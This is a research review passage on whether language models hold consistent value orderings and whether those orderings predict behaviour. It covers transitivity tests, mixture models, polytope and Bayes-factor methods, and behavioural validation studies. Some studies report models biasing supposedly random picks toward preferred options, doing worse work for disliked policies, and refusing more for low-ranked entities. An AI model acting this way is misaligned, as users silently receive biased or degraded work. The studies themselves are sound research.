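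The first step was to test whether a single ordering could explain the choices. For every set of three items, they measured how far the win rates fell short of strong transitivity. If A should beat C at least 90% of the time but does so only 80% of the time, the shortfall is 0.1. Some shortfalls will arise by chance, and a bootstrap estimated how large they should be:

1. Compute each item's Borda count, here its average win rate against all the others.
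2. Fit a curve in which the win rate never falls as the gap in Borda counts grows.
3. Simulate 1,000 data sets from that curve, with the real number of answers for each pair.
4. Compare the average shortfall in the real data with the simulated ones.

The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases. The test was repeated separately for each combination of wording and option order to rule out their effects. The excess remained significant, but its size varied greatly. The typical excess was 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

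They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry orderings. In this model, the language model first draws an ordering k with probability π_k. It then flips a fair coin with probability α_k, and otherwise follows that ordering's worths, w. The win rate of x over y is

Σ π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × w_xk/(w_xk + w_yk)]

The effective component count, exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k), summarises how many orderings the fit uses, where π_k is the weight on ordering k. It equals 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. An asterisk marks fits that did not converge properly.

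| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97* | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

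On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had one ordering, which favored saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Human answers to the same dilemmas gave a count of 2.57 orderings. The largest human component, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma 4 31B's ordering, while another, with 26%, favored saving doctors and executives. Gemma 3 12B had two components, which matched neither pattern and had no clear interpretation.

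Chawla and colleagues also held out all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their win rates. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ordering, with or without the coin flips. The mixture's gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Three models had counts of about three or more on city populations, so a high count does not guarantee better predictions.

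### Could a single ordering still explain the choices?

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices, but their test assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every item, so it rules out only some kinds of single ordering. When some items vary more than others, as in Thurstone's Case III, choices from a single ordering can violate strong transitivity. Borda counts also only approximate latent utilities, and the paper justifies the approximation for utilities close to their mean.

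A real majority cycle would be stronger evidence, because Case III cannot produce one. GPT-OSS 20B's choices between the athlete, the executive and the old woman form a majority cycle, but 50 items make 19,600 sets of three, and some will form cycles by chance. A more direct test of the claim would count the majority cycles and compare the total with simulations from a Case III model.

The paper's results also show that a model can fail the test without having several orderings. The excess shortfall was about 0.03 for Gemma 4 31B's choices on the moral dilemmas and about 0.08 for OLMo 3 7B's choices on half-lives. The mixture model found only one component in both cases, so something other than multiple orderings must have caused the violations.

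The factual tasks raise a different problem, because their components can disagree without representing competing values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked 50 cities by population, its largest component placed Denver 41st, while two others, with 41% of the weight between them, placed it third. Chawla and colleagues attribute these components to persistent confusion about particular cities, but interpret the components in moral dilemmas as competing values. The statistics are the same in both cases, so interpreting the moral components as values needs separate evidence.

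Other explanations remain open, including some that the paper acknowledges:

- **Correlated noise:** If one consideration shifts the utilities of several items together, the choices can look like a mixture. The model does not estimate such correlations.
- **Several dimensions:** A model may compare some pairs by age and others by profession. A single score cannot represent this, but neither does it require several complete orderings.
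- **Wording and option order:** The mixture model used win counts pooled over four wordings and both option orders. A component might therefore describe how the model answers one version of the question.

The better held-out predictions don't establish that the rankings come from several orderings, because the only single-ordering models in the comparison were Bradley-Terry models. A single ordering with unequal variances or correlated noise might have predicted the held-out rankings just as well.

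The highest counts are also the least certain. DeepSeek-R1's count of 4.89 on the moral dilemmas is close to the maximum of five components that the fit allowed. In tests on synthetic data, the method recovered a single ordering almost perfectly but was less accurate with five, especially for the scores of the smaller components. It also failed when random choices dominated.

Chawla and colleagues suggest checking the components against the models' written reasoning. A researcher could classify each piece of reasoning by its main concern, such as deception or hurt feelings, and test whether choices with different main concerns fit different orderings. If they did, that would support the components with evidence beyond the choices themselves.

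### Seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues tested for a mixture without estimating its components. They had five models compare violations of seven moral principles (authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity). Each violation was described in a one-sentence story, such as one about a boy throwing rocks at cows. The stories were divided into six blocks of seven, from most to least severe, and each model saw every pair within a block in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities for each model, or 60 sets in all.

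The next table shows how many of each model's 12 sets fitted a single order, how many fitted one decisively (with a probability of at least 0.9 for every pair), and how many fitted some mixture of orders.

| Model | Single order | Decisive single order | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
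| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Passing the single-order test in 36 sets is far better than chance. Only 0.24% of the possible patterns of majorities among seven items fit a single order, so a model with random majorities would pass about once in 400 sets.

But many of these orders depended on which story came first. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, reversing the presentation changed the order or the violations of transitivity. In Grok's first block, an extreme case, both presentations gave a single order, but the two orders disagreed on 20 of the 21 pairs. Grok must therefore have favoured the same position both times in those pairs. The second order passed the 0.9 test, so a decisive and perfectly transitive order can come almost entirely from position.

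### The linear ordering polytope

The test for a mixture uses the linear ordering polytope. Each strict order becomes a point with one coordinate for every pair of items, equal to 1 if the first item ranks higher and 0 if the second does. The polytope contains these points and all their weighted averages. Win rates lie in it exactly when some mixture of strict orders could produce them.

For three items, the coordinates are the win rates of A over B, B over C, and A over C. They form a cube with eight corners, of which six are orders and two are cycles. The polytope is what remains after cutting off the two cyclic corners, and its points satisfy

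0 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The upper limit holds because any order that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B. If A beats B in 90% of answers and B beats C in 90%, each of those reversals occurs in 10% of the orders. At most 20% of the orders can then put C above A, so A must beat C at least 80% of the time. No mixture of strict orders can therefore produce win rates of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.7 for A over C, even though the majority result for every pair agrees with the single order ABC. But the majority cycle from the first table of this section lies inside the polytope, because 0.52 + 0.52 − 0.44 = 0.60, which is between 0 and 1.

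The same kind of inequality fully describes the polytope for up to five items, but seven items require additional inequalities. Wasson and colleagues instead listed all 5,040 orders of the seven principles and used linear programming to look for weights on them that would reproduce the 21 probabilities.

Win rates can fail this test only if they come from separate choices. Win rates from any set of full rankings, including the twenty-ranking example, always lie inside the polytope because each ranking is already a strict order.

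Falling inside the polytope isn't evidence of several orderings either, because a single strict order is one of its corners and a model that chose at random would be at its centre.

### An order created by pooling

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the four models whose pooled choices fitted a single order also fitted a mixture of orders. All four pooled orders ranked violations of physical care as the worst and those of loyalty as the least bad. Averaging can mislead, most clearly for Gemini, whose average lay inside the polytope even though none of its 12 separate sets did.

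Pooling has this effect because of the polytope's shape. Averaging points inside it always gives a point inside, and averaging points outside it may do so too. Suppose a model has no preference among A, B and C but picks the first option 90% of the time. A researcher shows it the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A, then shows each pair in reverse order.

| Presentation | A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum in the inequality | Inside? |
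|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | No |
| Reversed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.7 | No |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

In this example averaging correctly removes a position bias, but it also hides the fact that neither set of choices was consistent.

The agreement between the four models may be partly due to the stories used. Human raters had judged the physical-care violations more serious than the loyalty violations in every block, so the models may have been responding to severity rather than ranking the principles.

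Pooling can also hide differences between models. In the study by Chawla and colleagues, Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar pooled rankings on the moral dilemmas, but some of their components differed.

### Why the two studies seem to conflict

A Bradley-Terry ordering is a mixture of strict orders, because each draw of its noisy utilities puts the items in some order. A fair coin flip is equivalent to an even mixture of all the orders. Every mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted therefore lies inside the polytope of mixtures of strict orders. But Wasson and colleagues found that 47 of their 60 sets lay outside it, and concluded that there was little evidence of sampling from several orders.

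Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to choices pooled over wordings and option orders, while Wasson and colleagues tested each block and presentation separately. When Wasson and colleagues pooled their data, the choices of four of the five models fell inside the polytope too.

They also used different standards of fit. A mixture model can predict win rates well without matching them exactly, while the polytope test gives only a pass or fail. Win rates of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 fail because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 is 1.01, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 1, but changing each rate by less than 0.004 would make them pass. In at least three of the 60 sets that failed the test, every pair followed a single order with a probability of 0.9 or more, so a strict order would have predicted every probability to within 0.1. The test allows for rounding errors, but the paper does not give the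 tolerance it used. Reporting each set's distance from the polytope would show which failures were large enough to matter.

First-token probabilities reveal such small failures. If a researcher instead sampled twenty answers for each pair in the last example, all three pairs would come out 20–0 about 36% of the time, and the data would fit a single order perfectly. A researcher who samples answers therefore needs a test that allows for chance, while one who uses exact probabilities needs a rule for deciding when a violation is too small to matter.

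The two kinds of data may also describe different behaviour. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities before any reasoning, while some of the models in the other study reasoned before choosing. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more reasoning tokens followed transitivity and other axioms of rational choice substantially better.

A set that falls well outside the polytope rules out a mixture of orderings with the same weights for every pair. The model could still have several orderings if the pair affects which one it uses. For example, a story about an animal might make the model more likely to use an ordering that favours physical care.

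### Allowing for chance with Bayes factors

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested sampled choices with a method that allows for chance. Ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 chose between simple gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. The gambles came in five sets of five, with the amounts and probabilities written in six formats. Using ten random seeds and both option orders, each model answered each pair within a set 20 times per format, for a total of 60,000 answers across all models.

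A Bayes factor compares how well two models predicted the data. Song and colleagues tested two transitive models, weak transitivity and a mixture of strict orders, each against a model that allowed any win rates. They treated a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for the transitive model, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

Of 600 Bayes factors, only 11 gave substantial evidence against a transitive model, ten against the mixture and one against weak transitivity. All 11 came from language models tuned for chat or instructions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six came from questions that gave the prize with a dollar sign and the chance as a percentage, so the format may have contributed.

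The mixture model thus clearly failed in 10 of 300 cases here, compared with 47 of 60 in the study of moral principles. The language models and questions differed, and so did the standard of evidence for a failure. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that a claim of intransitive preferences requires evidence beyond a reasonable doubt. The Bayes factors used here come closer to that standard, since they treat a small violation in twenty answers as inconclusive. The exact test used in the study of moral principles counts any violation beyond its numerical tolerance as a failure.

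In most cases the mixture also had a higher Bayes factor than weak transitivity, but this is weak evidence that the Llama models had several orderings. A more restrictive hypothesis gets a higher Bayes factor, provided that the data fit it. For five items, weak transitivity allows 12% of all possible sets of win rates and the mixture allows 5%, so their largest possible Bayes factors are about 8 and 20. If every pair of gambles split 10–10, the win rates would lie at the centre of the polytope. The mixture's Bayes factor would then be close to its maximum, while weak transitivity's would be about 1, because tiny changes in the win rates could produce either an order or a cycle. A language model that chose gambles at random could therefore appear to have a mixture of orderings. To rule this out, a researcher would need to check that the win rates differ from 0.5, then look in full rankings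 for judgements that change together.

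## Does a stable ordering predict what the model does elsewhere?

A model could give the same ordering under every wording and still behave in ways that don't follow it when nobody asks for a ranking. Psychologists call a measurement reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A valid ordering of values would reflect what guides the model's behaviour. If it ranked honesty above liberty, that would help predict how the model responds when the two conflict in a task.

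Low reliability limits validity because random noise in a ranking can't predict anything. Suppose that each value's score is a stable part plus random error, and define reliability as the share of the variation between values that comes from the stable part. Then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ordering × reliability of the behaviour measure)

In the twenty-ranking example, pairs of rankings have an average correlation of 0.54, which estimates the reliability of a single ranking. Even with a perfect measure of behaviour, we would expect a single ranking to have a correlation of at most √0.54, or 0.73, with behaviour. Averaging the twenty rankings raises the reliability to 20 × 0.54/(1 + 19 × 0.54) = 0.96 and the maximum expected correlation to √0.96, or 0.98.

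High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, because a constant bias, such as copying the order of the values in the prompt, also produces consistent rankings. Similarly, *ActTraitBench* (2026) notes that models often agree with contradictory statements in personality questionnaires, which makes standard reliability scores misleading.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire that measured five traits reliably. Scores on four of them predicted neither how people perceived a model's behaviour nor objective measures of it. People's ratings had reliabilities of only 0.31 to 0.62, so even a perfect questionnaire could have correlated with them at no more than about 0.56 to 0.79. The paper corrects for this, but the corrections rely on uncertain estimates, and many of the 25 models are closely related.

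### Ratings, choices and free answers

A mild test of validity keeps the situation the same and changes only the kind of answer. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gave 5,144 situations from four collections to 35 configurations, each a particular model with fixed settings. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs presented in both orders, and wrote their own answers without seeing the prepared ones.

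Seventeen configurations gave enough readable answers to compare ratings with choices. In the median configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ratings and choices were positively related in every collection for all 17, and ten also passed every check the researchers had set in advance. Failing a check doesn't show that a configuration's ratings and choices were unrelated.

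The researchers also used software to score the responses for ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, and compared the resulting orderings. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. A separate 40-item values questionnaire had almost no correlation with the free answers (0.04).

Part of the drop for free text may come from how values were measured. Ratings and choices use the same prepared responses and so share the same value scores, but each free answer has to be scored separately. The main scoring program found no value in 47% of free answers, and human annotators agreed only moderately. No configuration had enough scored text in all four collections, so Chetvergov and colleagues treat the match between ratings and free answers as unconfirmed rather than absent.

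Models also chose between their own earlier answer and the prepared responses. All 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own, with a median score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. This links what a model writes to what it later chooses, but the model may prefer its own answer for its style or detail rather than the values in it.

### Dollar values that don't add up

Models can also give incompatible numbers when asked about the same preference in two ways. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In some questions they asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and in others they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another.

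Suppose a model's answers put the most a traveller would pay at $400 for flight X and $340 for flight Y, and both cost $300. X is the better offer by $60, so Y's price would have to fall by $60 to match it. If the model's answer for that price cut is $20, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

The researchers asked each question 15 times and found the dollar values that best fit the average answers. They then tested whether the remaining errors were larger than sampling noise would produce. They ran this test nine times per model, once for each combination of three descriptions and three types of item. Five models failed all nine tests, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four. Qwen also had the largest errors for flights and hotels, so it probably failed fewer tests because its answers were noisier, not more consistent.

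The typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the listed price for flights and apartments, but between 19% and 45% for hotels. For each model, the two types of question clearly favoured opposite offers in only 1 to 6 of 48 comparisons. The type of question therefore changed the size of a preference much more often than its direction.

These models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the study provides little direct evidence of their own values. People also give inconsistent valuations, and Ford and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. But the result is a reason not to assume that fitted utilities are amounts that carry over to other questions.

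### Preferences offered as incentives

A stricter test is whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with their writing competition, in which winning would fund a particular outcome. Their fitted utilities were 94.4% accurate, partly because some comparisons were easy. In three of the four domains (religions, animals and countries), most outcomes combined a group with a number of lives saved, and the utilities rose almost perfectly with that number.

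The seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. For each comparison, one prompt offered an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three other language models, acting as blind judges, compared the two pieces in both orders.

The researchers used the same tasks to check whether other changes to the prompt affected quality. Ties are left out of the win rates.

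| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a great effort against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The utility comparison showed no reliable gain in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The effort instruction improved the work in 25 of them, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. The harmful outcomes, such as funding weapons aimed at ethnic groups, show that a stated outcome can affect quality. However, the researchers chose them because training had probably taught models to reject them, without using the fitted utilities.

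Zhou and Ackerman conclude that pairwise choices reveal how a model evaluates outcomes, but not desires that motivate it. They considered several other explanations, but a wider gap in utility did not reliably increase the win rate, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help. The models were also able to do better, since the effort instruction easily beat the ordinary prompt. Highly ranked outcomes gave no improvement over that prompt.

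One possible exception was the tenth of comparisons with the widest utility gaps, where the highly ranked outcome won 57.3% of the time. *do llms have desires*, a forum post about the study, reports that a similar result at the widest gaps came entirely from the policy domain, apparently because models did worse work for policies they disliked. The models may therefore put less effort into outcomes they reject without putting more into those they favour.

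Readers of the post objected that models may recognise the scenario as fake. The reply was that the models' work did change when the same kind of prompt described harmful outcomes, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. Another reader asked for human data, which the study doesn't have. We don't know how much better people would translate a text if a stranger promised to fund a cause they liked.

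The study also can't rule out a small effect. Judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons, and the interval for the win rate in the rest extends to 53.6%. If the true win rate were 51.2%, a study would need about 13,600 independent comparisons without ties to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

### Advice, refusals and persistence

Preferences predict some other kinds of behaviour much better. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five unnamed frontier models ranked 72 entities that might receive donations, then tested the models in separate conversations.

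- **Advice:** When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the ranking from the models' advice had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with their own preferences.
- **Refusals:** Models refused more often to give this advice when it involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.
- **Accuracy:** Models answered questions about short passages, and correct answers would earn money for an entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear effect.
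- **Longer tasks:** The researchers found no effect on tasks that required tools, but had too few trials to detect a small one.

The result for advice is weaker evidence than it seems, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are almost the same question. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) criticises many behavioural tests for being this similar to the questionnaires they are meant to check. The refusals are better evidence because the model was not ranking anything when it refused. But safety training could make a model both rank a controversial entity low and refuse to discuss it, without the ranking causing the refusal.

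A preference can also influence a model's choices when the model should ignore it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models score 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In a new conversation, a user asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activity it had scored higher, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's score and how often the model picked it.

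The correlation fell to 0.53 when GPT-5.5 could read a clock, and to 0.14 when it could flip a virtual coin. With the clock, it often checked the time before deciding which times would mean which activity. A coin leaves less room for this because heads usually means the first option. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed bias at lower reasoning settings but not at their highest.

These scores might reflect what the model thinks is good for the user rather than its own preferences. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of what the model thinks is good for the user. The model's own preferences usually predicted the picks better than these ratings did, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule out this possibility.

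In a smaller experiment, models were told to send money with a tool that always failed, and the measure was how many times each model tried. The number of attempts correlated with the model's stated liking for the recipient at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Repeated attempts are closer to effort than a choice between two options is, so these correlations seem to conflict with the null result for writing quality. But with only about fifteen recipients, a correlation as large as 0.42 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

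### Rankings built from ordinary questions

Researchers can also infer an ordering from a model's everyday answers and test it on other conversations. In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) used an existing set of 43,960 generated questions. Each question gave a model a chance to express two of 3,302 values, and a program graded how strongly the answer expressed each one. The researchers treated each question as a comparison of the two values and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, with a correction for questions worded to favour one value.

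The resulting rankings predicted the winner in 88.1% of held-out contests for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for o4-mini. Chance is 50% for all three. Each value appeared in only about 27 contests on average, so the position of any one value is uncertain.

The researchers then had an automated auditor hold longer conversations with four of the more predictable models, testing twenty pairs of values. The higher-ranked values usually came out ahead in the conversations too, but less reliably for GPT-4.1-mini, which had smaller gaps between its values. It put "dramatic craft" 1.73 above "narrative restraint" on the Bradley-Terry scale, while Grok-4 put it 7.10 above. The researchers had selected pairs with large predicted differences, so the results don't show how well the rankings would predict behavior for pairs with smaller differences.

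The rankings did not help predict refusals. Hua and colleagues took questions that a model might or might not refuse and rewrote them to include values it ranked highly. This generally made no difference to whether the model refused. They suggest that training gives models something like firm rules about refusals that override other values.

However, the rewritten questions were a weak test. In one, a user asked for insulting claims about women drivers and mentioned doing well in a calculus exam. The exam was included to appeal to Grok-4's high ranking of "academic excellence", but answering would not have served that value, so a model acting on that value had no added reason to comply.

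### A habit of answering or a weak influence?

These results may mean that the ordering describes only how a model answers questions that ask it to rank or compare. Alternatively, the ordering may reflect a real but weak influence on behaviour, which instructions, helpfulness training and safety rules usually override. Slama and colleagues raise both possibilities to explain the small effects on accuracy that they found.

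The incentive experiments are the strongest evidence that the ordering is only a habit of answering. Offering to save many lives instead of a few did not affect the writing, although other changes to the prompt did. Similarly, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment in questions designed to reveal preferences than in strategic games. The inconsistent dollar values are weaker evidence, because there could be a single underlying order even if each type of question had its own scale.

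If preferences are a weak influence, they should matter most when a task leaves the model free to choose. The random picks fit this prediction, since the bias shrank as the tools left GPT-5.5 less freedom. The repeated attempts to send money also fit, since the model had no instructions on when to give up. An answering habit could explain the random picks, because they are still choices between two options, but it explains the repeated attempts less well.

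Each of the two readings may be right about a different kind of behaviour. So far, preferences predict which option a model picks or recommends much better than they predict how well it does a task. A ranking that puts honesty first might therefore help predict whether a model recommends telling a friend the truth, but not how carefully it checks its own facts.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would fix the ordering and its predictions before collecting any behavioural data, and would use only pairs whose order the rankings had settled. In the twenty-ranking example, the rankings settle that honesty ranks above fairness, but not that it ranks above care. If the model then failed to favour honesty over care, we couldn't tell whether the ordering was invalid or simply wrong about that pair.

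Researchers should test the prediction on a task the model carries out, not on another ranking question. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) has twenty models choose between tasks that they must then do, and *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checks test scores against realistic tasks. To test a predicted ordering of honesty and fairness, a researcher could ask a model to write a reference for a student whose classmates had all received exaggerated ones. An honest reference would put the student at an unfair disadvantage. Judges who didn't know the prediction could then score how much the model exaggerated.

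The task must also allow the model's preference to affect its behaviour. As in the incentive experiments, some other change to the prompt should be able to shift the behaviour. Otherwise, we can conclude little from a null result. Repeating each task would show how reliable the behaviour measure is and therefore how high a correlation to expect.

The model's own ordering should also predict its behaviour better than another model's ordering. *AI Revealed Preferences* found that all twenty models had similar preferences over questions and work tasks. If GPT-5.5's ranking predicted Claude's behaviour as well as Claude's own ranking did, the prediction might come from ideas most models share about what is good or acceptable.

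Even if a preference predicts behaviour, it might not cause it. To test this, researchers could train a model to reverse one preference, without training it on the behavioural task, and see whether its behaviour also changes. They could also vary the competing pressures, for example by comparing versions of a model with more and less helpfulness training. If preferences influence behaviour but helpfulness training overrides them, they should predict behaviour better in the versions with less of that training. The amount of training should make little difference if the ordering only reflects how the model answers ranking questions.
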